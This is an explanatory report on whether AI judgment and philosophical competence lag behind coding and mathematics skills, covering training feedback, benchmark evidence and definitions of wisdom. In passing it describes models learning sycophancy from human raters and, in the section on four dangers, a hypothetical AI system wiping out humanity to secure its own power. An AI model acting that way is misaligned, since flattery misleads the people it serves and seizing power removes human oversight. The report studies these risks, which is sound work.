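# Wisdom and philosophical competence as a priority in AI development

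## What is being proposed, and where the idea came from

The automation of wisdom and philosophy is a small research area within artificial intelligence (AI). People who work on it ask whether AI systems can acquire good judgment as well as technical skill, and whether developers and funders should deliberately pursue that. They mostly use "wisdom" to mean judgment that avoids large errors in novel, ambiguous or high-stakes situations, though other definitions exist. Philosophical competence is the ability to reason well about questions whose answers nobody can observe, such as which beings matter morally.

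A plan can be clever without being wise. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (2024), describes a plan in which every step follows sensibly from the one before, but the planner has forgotten its purpose and ends up working against it. He also considers it wise to notice when an old way of dividing up a subject has bad assumptions built into it. The worry behind the research area is that AI development will produce a great deal of cleverness but much less wisdom, just as people start to rely on AI systems for their most important decisions.

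### The argument in six steps

Set out in order, the case for acting on that worry looks like this:

1. AI systems will take over more and more kinds of thinking.
2. Training favours skills whose results are easy to check.
3. So wise and philosophical judgment may lag behind skills such as coding and mathematics.
4. Some of the largest decisions people ever face may fall in the period of that lag.
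5. Deliberate work can narrow the gap.
6. So that work deserves priority now.

Each step can fail even if the others hold, so each needs to be tested separately. AI could take over most thinking, but training could still reward judgment well enough. Judgment could lag and then catch up before anything important depends on it. The gap could be real and dangerous, but nobody may know how to narrow it because wisdom simply comes with general intelligence. In that case, money spent on wisdom would mostly speed up AI progress. A funder who accepts the first five steps may still think other safety work is more urgent.

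### How training works, and why checking matters

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It is first trained to predict text. The model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a word, and the training program then adjusts the numbers to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. After trillions of adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly. Because the training text contains both good and bad reasoning, the model has learned from both.

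Next, developers train the model with rewards. They give it tasks, let it make many attempts, score the attempts, and adjust the model's numbers so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. The result depends on the scoring. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a program compares the model's answer with the right one. For software, it runs tests. This kind of scoring takes so few resources that developers can repeat it millions of times, and it relies on ground truth, an independent standard for whether an output is right or wrong.

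Nobody has an answer key for whether insects can suffer. Developers can ask people to rate the model's essays on the question, or train a second model to imitate those ratings, but both methods measure what raters find convincing, so a well-written essay with a subtle mistake may score very well. The asymmetry in step 2 is that feedback on such questions is more expensive and less reliable than feedback on questions with answer keys. Models can still learn some philosophy, because they read a lot of it in the prediction stage and skill in one subject can carry over to another.

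Automated AI research would raise the stakes. AI systems would do a large share of the work of building better AI systems, including writing the code, running the experiments and deciding what to try next. If each generation speeds up work on its successor, progress could accelerate itself, which researchers call an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, estimates how quickly research effort would then grow. The computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and the efficiency of running a model of given ability about tenfold, which multiplies to 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. Once total AI effort matches human effort, nearly all further growth would therefore come from AI, and the paper forecasts a century's worth of technological progress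 in less than ten years. This extrapolates trends as they stood in early 2025, and the paper forecasts a smaller speed-up in fields with slow experiments, such as drug development.

Human decisions would not speed up to match. The paper illustrates this by compressing the events of 1925 to 2025 into a single decade. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a quite different and much riskier course. Cases like this one are the basis for step 4 of the argument, that decisions come faster and are less familiar, and that some are hard to reverse.

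### Differential technological development

The idea that developers should push one kind of progress ahead of another is older than language models. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called it differential technological development. He thought people probably could not prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but could influence how fast various technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order. He therefore argued that they should slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. One of his examples was biotechnology, where governments can fund vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delay the development and spread of biological weapons, so that the protection is in place before the threat is widespread.

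This principle can be hard to apply. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Michael Nielsen (2024) grants that some cases are clear, such as flame-retardant building materials and safer aircraft engineering. He is less sure about new technologies, which are the ones the concept is meant to help with. A missile shield protects a country, but it may also make that country readier to strike first because it no longer fears retaliation. Bostrom's own 2002 paper listed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth accelerating, because it would help people manage the risks of nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people today would classify it that way. He also thinks Bostrom dismisses bans too quickly, and compares them to door locks, which most people use even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He advises funders to keep re-evaluating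 whether a line of work is protective, using independent evaluators from different backgrounds.

The same doubt applies to wisdom, since a system with better judgment in unfamiliar situations is also more capable. Cotton-Barratt asks whether the whole programme is just ordinary capabilities work, and his answer begins with "Maybe!" He expects that high performance would require much more advanced general abilities than the systems of 2024 had. But he claims that at any given level of general ability, wisdom could keep up or fall behind, and that developers may be able to influence which happens.

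### From a general idea to a research area

In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon extended Bostrom's idea from technologies to knowledge, calling it "differential intellectual progress". They proposed putting intellectual progress that reduces risk ahead of progress that increases it, so that scientific, philosophical and technical work on AI safety outpaces work on AI capability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) built on this and argued for advancing philosophical reflection in society at large. It asks the reader to imagine that medieval people had raced to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions would have improved along the way, but not nearly as much as they did over the centuries that actually passed. The essay also passes on suggestions for improving public decisions, such as forecasting tournaments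 and prediction markets, but notes that these would speed up technology too and that armies might use them. Its tentative conclusion is that direct work on AI is worth more per dollar than encouraging reflection in general.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and digital currency, turned the general idea into a specific warning about AI. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (2019), he argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and he listed the ways he knew of that this might happen. People could solve the important problems in advance and build the answers into AI. They could solve what he calls metaphilosophy, by coming to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that understanding into AI. An AI could learn philosophical reasoning from humans.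 Humanity could halt technological progress after AI and think for thousands of years or more. Or AI systems could remain correctable by their users and keep them safe until enough users had worked out the answers. Dai thought something would probably go wrong on every route, given competition and the difficulty of coordination.

The discussion below that post contains the lag worry in nearly its present form. Developers might build systems that are worse at philosophy, relative to their technical ability, than humans are, because the market pays more for technical ability. A sceptical commenter replied that the gap might well shrink, on the grounds that humans are only barely capable of philosophy and AI may therefore have more room to improve there than in technology. The commenter also pointed out that philosophy already moves more slowly than technology, and asked whether AI would widen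 the gap faster than it would have grown anyway, which is the question that matters for policy. In a thread titled *Philosophy as meta problem solving*, Dai went further and suggested that even the invention of logic, proof and scientific method may have been a mistake from this point of view, because it sped up science permanently and philosophy only for a while.

Dai's most accessible version of the argument compares philosophy with hands. When he wrote *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* in January 2024, image generators produced beautiful landscapes and people with six fingers. Hands were a small part of the training images and often blurred, so the models learned them badly. Good philosophy is also scarce in training text, and much of what is called philosophy is no help. Hands were fixable because anyone can recognize a bad one, anatomy is well understood, and developers can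 always take more photographs. Philosophy is harder to fix because good new examples are slow to produce, the principles of good reasoning are unclear, and observers struggle to tell whether a model is improving. Dai later noted that generated hands had improved a lot, which fits his account.

Commenters asked Dai whether the problem would solve itself. One asked why models could not learn from existing philosophical literature and human feedback, and pointed out that people would hesitate to hand power to a system they could see was bad at philosophy. This objection is fair when the incompetence is visible, but weaker when a system sounds competent. The commenter conceded that the difficulty of judging whether philosophy is good is a more plausible source of trouble, but doubted that philosophy should be treated differently from other hard-to-judge outputs, such as economic policy. Dai answered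 that people can probably recover from bad economic policies.

For years, few others took up Dai's concern. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he reported that he had listened to every recent podcast on AI risk he could find and that nobody had raised the subject. One reader replied that he avoided it because the concept was so broad that it contained everything, because philosophy without regular contact with reality mostly confuses people, and because regulation and practical safety work could not wait. These are objections to steps 5 and 6. The second objection is especially awkward for Dai because the reader takes the lack of feedback as a reason to work on something else.

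Andreas Stuhlmüller had meanwhile worked on the problem as an engineer. Before large language models existed, he founded Ought, a non-profit that looked for ways to use AI to advance wisdom ahead of other abilities. He went on to co-found and run Elicit, a company that builds AI for high-quality reasoning, starting with scientific research.

In 2024, Cotton-Barratt and AI Impacts, a group that studies the likely effects of AI, held the topic's first public event, an essay competition with $25,000 in prizes, including a planned $10,000 for the winner. Cotton-Barratt asked entrants what automating wisdom and philosophy would require, and how it might or might not happen. They could write about wisdom, philosophy, the research that would eventually be needed, or the institutions that could do that research and help people trust AI advice when it deserves trust. Of the ninety entries, only one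 was obviously written by a language model. The judges were Stuhlmüller, the philosophers Brad Saad and David Manley, and the researcher Linh Chi Nguyen. Dai had agreed to join them but withdrew because of timing. The judges changed the planned prizes, awarding four top prizes and ten smaller ones of $500.

They also published their criticism alongside their praise. Nguyen had reservations about highly conceptual work on what wisdom is, because it is a long way from any practical effect. Manley advised readers of one prize-winning series to also read, as a counterweight, an essay that argues tentatively against making AIs "wise". Among other things, he worried that people would trust the seemingly deep insights of AI systems without being able to see any reasoning behind them.

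Academics have taken other approaches to the subject. In *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros expect AI to speed up philosophical progress, possibly affecting the field as much as writing did. They want philosophers to help build the tools. In 2026 Samuel Johnson and colleagues argued in a scientific journal for wiser machines, emphasizing metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking.

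Forethought now works on the neighbouring topic of AI for epistemics, meaning systems and tools that help people and institutions reach accurate and well-considered beliefs. It has also published both sides of the dispute about a lag. Its interview with Dai, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, discusses whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must trail dangerously behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science. Its essay *Can AI do philosophy?* gives reasons for optimism, one of which is that philosophy needs no laboratory. For example, nobody has to run a physical experiment to work on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted the choice. This removes one obstacle but not Dai's, because mathematics needs no laboratory either and has the further advantage that a program can verify a proof.

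### Four dangers

Cotton-Barratt named four things that could go wrong from a lack of wisdom or philosophical competence. They differ in who makes the mistake and what kind of mistake it is.

Unwise human actions are those that people later regret and that a wiser adviser could have warned them against. AI development makes such actions more likely because it puts people in situations where experience is little help. For example, a government might have two days to decide whether to let a new model run part of its air defence, with no precedent to go by.

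Human philosophical errors are practical mistakes caused by a wrong view on a philosophical question. For example, a parliament may have to decide whether AI systems have rights. Treating conscious systems as property could be an enormous wrong, while giving rights to systems that aren't conscious might lead people to accept heavy restrictions that benefit no one.

Unwise AI actions are rare, damaging steps by systems that people have given the power to act. The extreme case is an AI system that wipes out humanity to secure its own power, then regrets it after the kind of reflection a wiser system might have done before acting.

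Philosophical errors by AI matter most if very advanced systems come to run much of the world. Such a system might have to take a position on acausal trade, a proposed form of cooperation in which agents who can never communicate rely only on predictions of each other's reasoning. The system would make a serious mistake by engaging in acausal trade if the idea makes no sense, or by refusing if it does.

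Cotton-Barratt declined to say which of the four is the most worrying because the area was too little explored. A funder will soon have to decide, because the remedies differ. Mistakes by people call for advisers they consult and have good reason to trust, while mistakes by AI systems call for good judgment in the systems themselves, since a human adviser is of little use once a system acts without consulting anyone. For philosophical errors by AI, he also mentions a remedy that doesn't require wise AI, which is that people could agree on which parts of their thinking they will not delegate.

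## Checking that wise judgment lags behind other capabilities

Step 3 of the argument is the prediction that judgment on unfamiliar, hard-to-check questions will lag behind skills such as coding. The way developers train models gives a good reason to expect this. By October 2026 researchers had also begun to test the prediction, with mixed results. Models were clearly worse at some kinds of judgment than at engineering, but in one careful experiment on research judgment, the best model had overtaken human experts.

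### How feedback could produce a lag

A developer training a model to write software might score each program with a test suite (a collection of automatic checks) that returns one result per minute. In a 90-day run, one training environment would produce 90 × 24 × 60 = 129,600 results, and the developer can run many environments at once.

Now suppose the developer wants the same model to advise companies on whether to enter a new market, and that it takes five years to see how a decision turned out. The 90-day run produces no verdicts. More computers don't help, because every copy of the environment has to wait the same five years. Even then, the outcome depends on luck and other people's decisions as well as the advice. Some choices never get a verdict. If a government turns down a treaty, nobody finds out what the treaty would have done.

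Developers can ask people for their opinion instead. A specialist who spends half an hour on each piece of advice and works eight hours a day, with no days off, delivers 1,440 verdicts in 90 days, while the test suite delivers 90 times as many. Her verdicts are also less reliable, and a model that learns to convince her can learn sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Her expertise only partly protects against these problems. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) describes two studies by Chenglei Si and colleagues. In blind comparisons, experts rated research ideas from language models as more novel than ideas from people, but the models' advantage disappeared when researchers carried the ideas out.

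Experts also disagree with each other. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had AI safety researchers score research proposals. On a first reading, the researchers' preferences matched only 53 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68 per cent after the researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and Baig and colleagues kept only strongly held preferences. Better human feedback is therefore possible, but each usable judgment takes more expert time.

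Wei Dai attributes the lag to poor data efficiency. Current models need far more examples than a person does to learn the same thing, and they compensate by training on a lot of data quickly. That works for games, coding and mathematics, where developers can supply plenty of data or feedback. Developers can't do the same for philosophy and long-run strategy, so the inefficiency holds models back there. If Dai is right, developers must either find many more good examples or build models that learn as much from a few examples as people do. Dai finds the second option scary because such models would also be more capable at everything else.

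Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026), in *Cognitive Dark Matter*, reach a similar view from cognitive science and neuroscience. They argue that progress concentrates where training data and measurements are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. Text on the internet mostly records what people concluded, and much less often how they noticed they were going wrong. Measurement is uneven too. Mineault and colleagues collected the 37 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) that three leading developers reported at the launch of their late-2025 models. Almost all tested skills such as planning and logical reasoning, and only two clearly went further, into adapting to unfamiliar rules or understanding other people. A language model sorted the benchmarks, so the count is rough, but it fits the worry that a weakness can persist because nobody is looking for it. Companies also have commercial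 reasons to train checkable skills first.

All of this predicts slower learning where feedback is scarce, but not how much slower, because skill can carry over from one subject to another.

### What replaying past cases can and cannot repair

Developers can test a model's judgment on past decisions whose results are already known, which avoids waiting five years for every verdict. They can describe a decision as it looked at the time, ask the model what to do, and compare its answer with what happened. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports a test of this kind in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). It found 129 moments in real research sessions when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various models only the work up to that moment and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the person or the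 model had chosen the better step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and its best model of April 2026 won 64 per cent.

Replaying cases removes the wait for outcomes and lets developers reuse the same case for every new model. But nobody followed the model's suggestion, so the judge has to guess how it would have worked out. Anthropic also picked moments when the person had probably made a poor choice, and it warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison of human and machine judgment. The percentages are more useful for comparing one model with the next than for comparing models with people.

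Strategic judgment is harder to test by replaying past decisions. Historians know what followed Kennedy's blockade of Cuba, but not what would have followed an air strike, so nobody can confidently mark a model's answer right or wrong. The famous cases are also in the model's training data, so a good answer may come from memory. The decisions that matter most to the argument, such as how much AI research to hand over to AI systems, have few or no precedents.

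A replay also requires some record of success, and the records that are easiest to get can be misleading. *TastyBench*, an early-stage project, used how quickly papers gather citations. Models close to the frontier were quite bad at predicting this from summaries, but the project's researchers suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research choices. For philosophical questions, there is usually no outcome to look up. Cotton-Barratt suggested a "science of philosophy" that would test models on new questions with the ground truth held back. For example, developers could train a model only on text written before 1963 and see whether it finds the counterexamples that Edmund Gettier published that year against defining knowledge as justified true belief. This would work only for the few questions on which most philosophers came to agree.

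### Evidence for a lag

Models have improved very fast on tasks with a fixed goal and a quick score. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about a 52-fold one in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. On CORE-Bench, where a model must reproduce a published study from its code and data, scores rose from roughly 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly perfect fifteen months later. Mineault and colleagues include programming, mathematics and biology among the fields that are advancing rapidly. But Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goals itself.

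Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, compared engineering and judgment in one experiment. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers, by different teams, under submission to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave each question to an AI agent, a model that can use tools and work through many steps on its own, and the original researchers then graded the agent's paper as if reviewing for a conference. One question was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model built for tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for specialised chips and open access to the web.

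The agent did all the engineering. It debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In the personas project, the agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. In the other project, it ruled out six approaches within fourteen hours, then argued that no such detector could exist, although it still had 110 hours before its original deadline. One researcher called this "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. Both runs ended with more than half of the money for model use unspent.

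A second copy of the model reviewed the agent's drafts over fifteen rounds without accepting any, and raised many of the objections that the researchers raised later. The agent responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims when it should have started again. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use them to supply the verdicts that are missing from training, which would reduce the feedback problem. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether their reviewer could do this, because both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate. Another benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), gives grounds for doubt. It contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals, each with the soundness scores that human reviewers had given the original submission. According to Kanke, the work revealed a strong bias towards approval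 in models that judge proposals.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. However, they saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, although this agent used its whole budget in just over two days. They had asked twelve collaborators for predictions beforehand, and the median collaborator gave the agent a 30 per cent chance of at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected it to get stuck on errors it couldn't fix. That expectation was wrong, but the collaborators' doubts about the agent's judgment were better founded.

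Baig and colleagues provide a different kind of evidence, because in their test a model only has to choose between two finished proposals. They kept 92 pairs on which researchers largely agreed, and estimate that another researcher would make the same choice 77 per cent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60 per cent. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were at the frontier on general agentic tasks, scored close to chance. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so the ranking of the models means little, but the gap between the models and the researchers is harder to dismiss. On a separate set of 74 pairs, in which the two proposals addressed different questions, Fable 5 scored 69 per cent. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap. However, they score models by agreement with human experts, so a model with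 better judgment than the experts would lose points when it correctly disagreed with them.

Newer models still have this weakness. In October 2026 Kanke gave six frontier models seven recent papers on language technology. Working alone or as a team of copies, each model proposed five small follow-up experiments per paper and ranked them by promise. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models assessed the results. They judged 194 experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these also went beyond the original paper in a way that wasn't obvious. The experiment a model ranked first was the assessors' favourite 38 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a random pick. That was only 3 percentage points better than always picking the experiment the model wrote down first, with a margin of error from −8 to +15. Kanke had no human researchers for comparison, so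 we don't know whether people would have done better.

Performance on long tasks is another clue. If a task has *n* steps and a system gets each one right with probability *p*, it completes the task with probability *pⁿ*. When the risk of failure is constant, the task length that a system completes 80 per cent of the time is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32 times the length it completes half the time. A lower ratio means that failures cluster early and that a system that gets past the early part tends to finish, as one would expect if it notices its mistakes and recovers from them. Mineault and colleagues calculate a ratio of about 0.2 for models since GPT-4 and 0.04 for people. Over the same period, the task length that models complete half the time grew 240-fold, from 4 minutes to 16 hours, but the ratio barely changed. They think models lack metacognition. This is suggestive, but the human ratio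 comes from a curve through only two estimates, that people complete half of tasks lasting about 90 minutes and a fifth of those lasting 16 hours.

Almost all this evidence is about research and engineering. None of these experiments tested wisdom as such, for example by having a model decide which beings matter morally or advise a government in a crisis. Judgment about AI research should be among the easier kinds to train, because researchers can eventually check it by experiment. A lag there therefore makes a lag in philosophy more likely but doesn't establish it.

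### The case that judgment improves by default

Some people expect wise judgment to catch up as models improve in general. Cotton-Barratt's essay competition listed this as an open question. For research, Anthropic suggests that choosing good problems and recognising dead ends may be "just another AI capability" that models fail at for a time and then master, as they did with explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles. Every ability that Anthropic can measure has followed the same upward curve so far. Claude's success rate on Anthropic staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 per cent in May 2026. Another copy of Claude decided what counted as success, so this result partly depends on the judgment in question.

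The strongest evidence for the optimists is from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026). *TasteVal* is meant to measure how well a model designs experiments and interprets the results, without giving it credit for good coding. The model described experiments in words, and a separate agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and reported back. The test had eight new AI research tasks, each with a budget of 40 hours on one specialised chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, who worked through the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2.

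Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at roughly a thirtieth of the experts' cost. GPT-4's multiplier was 0.03. The best available model's multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores without regard to computing time, they found a steady doubling every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models have become much quicker at finding what an expert would find, but their final results have improved more slowly.

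These tasks have the features that, according to the feedback argument, should favour AI. Scoring usually takes less than ten minutes and has little noise, and somebody else has already chosen the problem. But the models were worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human runs, the experts first measured how much results vary by chance, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. A language model classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a truly invented component. The human submissions had none either, so this result doesn't show a difference between the models and the experts.

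In a further trial, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, so the models had to work out for themselves what counted as progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. If the trend of the past year applies, with the multiplier doubling about every three months, losing half of it would set a model back about three months, which is a small lag. The samples were too small for either drop to be statistically significant, and the experts had been able to see the scoring method, which makes the models look worse by comparison. The tasks also still had a definite score, and an agent can make a good guess at what a machine-learning task rewards. It has no comparable way to guess what would count as the right answer about insect suffering.

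Forecasting results support the same conclusion. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' accuracy is already halfway between that of a naive guess, which repeats the previous score, and the limit set by random noise. On the current trend, it would be 90 per cent of the way there by October 2030. In Kanke's experiments, the models' forecasts of whether a result would pass a stated threshold had an average squared error of 0.192, against 0.240 for always predicting the typical success rate. Four of the six models overestimated how often their experiments would pass and two underestimated it, which complicates the claim by Mineault and colleagues that current models consistently overrate their abilities. But experiments like these produce results within hours, so forecasting them is another kind of judgment that can be checked against a known answer.

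The dispute is therefore about whether judgment learned on questions that are answered quickly carries over to questions that are never answered. If it does, the default view is right and the lag may last only months. The failed papers may be weak evidence against such transfer, because they came from Opus 4.8, whose multiplier in the same experiment was 0.84, slightly below the experts. Opus 5.5 might do better with the same two questions. These results don't settle the larger question of whether wisdom simply comes with general intelligence.

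### Why timing matters

Even a short lag could matter if AI research speeds up during it. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says line counts measure quantity rather than quality and almost certainly overstate the productivity gain. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

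OpenAI has published less precise claims. In July 2026 it announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, saving its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on safety and capabilities OpenAI released with the model doesn't mention this contribution. Both companies are describing their own products, and their figures mostly cover carrying out research, not choosing its direction. In early 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied agents inside four leading laboratories. Kanke reports that it found no evidence that any laboratory relied on the agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

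So people were still directing the work, but each of them was directing more of it. Anthropic argues that progress would compound even if Claude never acquired good research judgment, because staff could spend their time on direction and leave the rest to Claude. If research ran at four times its old pace, four years' worth of research at the old pace would happen during a one-year lag in judgment. The people in charge would have to make all the decisions that came with it, and their AI advisers would be much better at carrying out a plan than at judging whether it was wise.

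Poor judgment could also delay the intelligence explosion as well as make it more dangerous, because an AI system that can't tell a promising direction from a dead end will be slow to build its own successor. How much protection this gives depends on how much AI progress needs open-ended research, which Kirgis and colleagues don't claim to know. Anthropic thinks most progress is incremental and comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, in which case the protection is weak.

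Improvement in AI research judgment is good news, but it may also leave less time before AI far exceeds human ability. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, its median date for such AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. The estimated chance that better research judgment alone could set off self-sustaining acceleration rose from 51 to 88 per cent. Jaffe and Sherburn call these naive extrapolations because they assume that a trend from small, quickly scored tasks holds for research at full scale. A model can get better at choosing experiments without getting better at moral or political questions. If that happens, people would face difficult decisions sooner, without better advice on how to make them.

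### What would show the gap growing or closing

The most direct approach would be to repeat the hidden-score trial with each new model. Opus 4.5 kept 40 per cent of its multiplier when the scoring method was hidden, and Opus 5.0 kept 49 per cent. A rising share in later models would mean that the gap is closing, a share that stays near half would mean that it is steady, and a falling share would mean that models depend more on the score as they improve. The rise from 40 to 49 per cent is not yet evidence that the gap is closing, because the margins of error run from 13 to 110 per cent for one model and from 19 to 104 per cent for the other.

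Unpublished papers could provide a second series. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models on a larger set of them. If the original researchers began to accept the agents' papers about as often as conferences accept human ones, that would be strong evidence that the gap was closing. If newer models again did flawless engineering but their papers still scored 1 and 2, that would mean the gap was growing. For the choice between proposals, the measure to track is the difference between the models' 60 per cent and the researchers' 77. To tell a 5-point improvement from noise, Baig and colleagues would need about 740 pairs instead of 92, assuming that the two models' mistakes are unrelated. In Kanke's experiment, the first sign of progress would be a ranking that is clearly better than the order in which the model wrote down its ideas.

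Philosophy and long-run strategy need their own measurements over time, because improvements in research judgment may not carry over to them. The unpublished-paper method could be adapted for philosophy by giving a model the question from a paper that only the philosopher who wrote it has read. That philosopher would then grade the model's answer alongside colleagues' attempts. Graders would still favour their own views, so each answer would need several graders from opposing schools. For strategy, researchers could record advice from models and human experts on real decisions now, then score both as the outcomes arrive. Even the first scores would come too late to guide a funder who has to decide this year.

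## Choosing a definition of wisdom that can be worked with

To measure a model's progress in philosophy or long-run strategy, researchers first have to decide what counts as good judgment on such questions. Philosophers have long agreed that wisdom matters. *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2026) lists Boethius, Anselm, Avicenna, Averroes and Maimonides among those who ranked it above every other good that concerns knowledge. But to train a model to be wise, developers also need a definition of wisdom. People who want to build wiser AI have proposed several, which can lead to different advice about the same decision.

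### Four definitions

Cotton-Barratt and his fellow organisers defined wisdom by its results, as thinking or planning that is good at avoiding large-scale errors. A careful argument, a hunch and an old rule all count if they help people avoid disaster. The definition leaves out wisdom about small matters, such as a mother's advice that reconciles her quarrelling children. It also covers things nobody would call wise, such as a program that prevents disasters by calculating whether a bridge will carry its load.

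Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, start from the kind of problem that wisdom solves. They call a problem intractable when analytic techniques such as optimisation don't work on it, which can happen for several reasons. The values at stake may have no common scale. The choice may change what the person choosing wants, as having a child can. It may be impossible to list the outcomes, let alone give them probabilities. Tiny differences at the start may decide the result. The situation may keep changing, or lie far outside anyone's experience. The best answer may take more computing than anyone has.

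On this account, people handle such problems with two layers of strategies. Object-level strategies, which an earlier version of the paper called task-level, produce possible answers. They include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation will unfold, and formal tools such as a doctor's risk score. Their answers often conflict, as "look before you leap" conflicts with "he who hesitates is lost". Metacognitive strategies manage them by gathering the information they need, choosing between them when they conflict, and checking whether the result makes sense. Johnson and colleagues name six:

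- knowing the limits of one's knowledge;
- deferring to people who know more;
- considering different ways a situation could unfold;
- noticing how this situation differs from others;
- seeking other perspectives;
- balancing conflicting interests.

This definition leaves out ordinary self-checking on problems with clear answers, such as going over a sum again. It also doesn't require a good result, so a committee could meet it by consulting everyone, admitting its ignorance and weighing every interest, and still cause a catastrophe. One of the paper's own examples fits the definition poorly. Daphne, a world-class cardiologist, wisely consults a junior colleague because he knows more about a patient's history, but her problem hardly seems intractable, since she just needs facts that he has.

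Rudolf Laine won the competition's largest prize, $7,000 according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, for essays that connect wisdom with stored experience. He distinguishes two ways of finding a good answer to a problem *x*. In direct optimisation, a person or program searches the available options for the *y* with the highest estimated value *r(x, y)*. In amortised optimisation, most of the work happened earlier, when past cases shaped a function *g*, and the person or program now just answers *g(x)*. A chess player uses direct optimisation when working through possible moves, and amortised optimisation when, after thousands of games, they see the right move at a glance.

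Laine argues that a lot of wisdom is stored judgment. The Fuegians of South America made arrows in 14 steps, with seven tools and six materials, by a method that no single person could have invented. Stored judgment matters for large decisions because searching through every option takes too long. With ten options at each of ten steps, a planner has ten billion plans to compare, so she needs experience to know which ones to ignore. Laine sets aside most of ethics and the ability to live a fulfilling life. He adds that a wise person, in his sense, need not be good.

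Language models are a difficult case for this definition. By Laine's figures, training GPT-4 reportedly took about 10²⁵ calculations, while producing one word fragment takes about 5 × 10¹⁴. Training therefore took as many calculations as producing 20 billion fragments. Nearly all of the model's ability is stored, yet Laine judged in 2024 that such models had less deep wisdom than people. He also points out that stored judgment loses value when the world changes quickly, as it did after the industrial revolution. If AI speeds up change, this kind of wisdom will be least useful in the period that worries people who want wiser AI.

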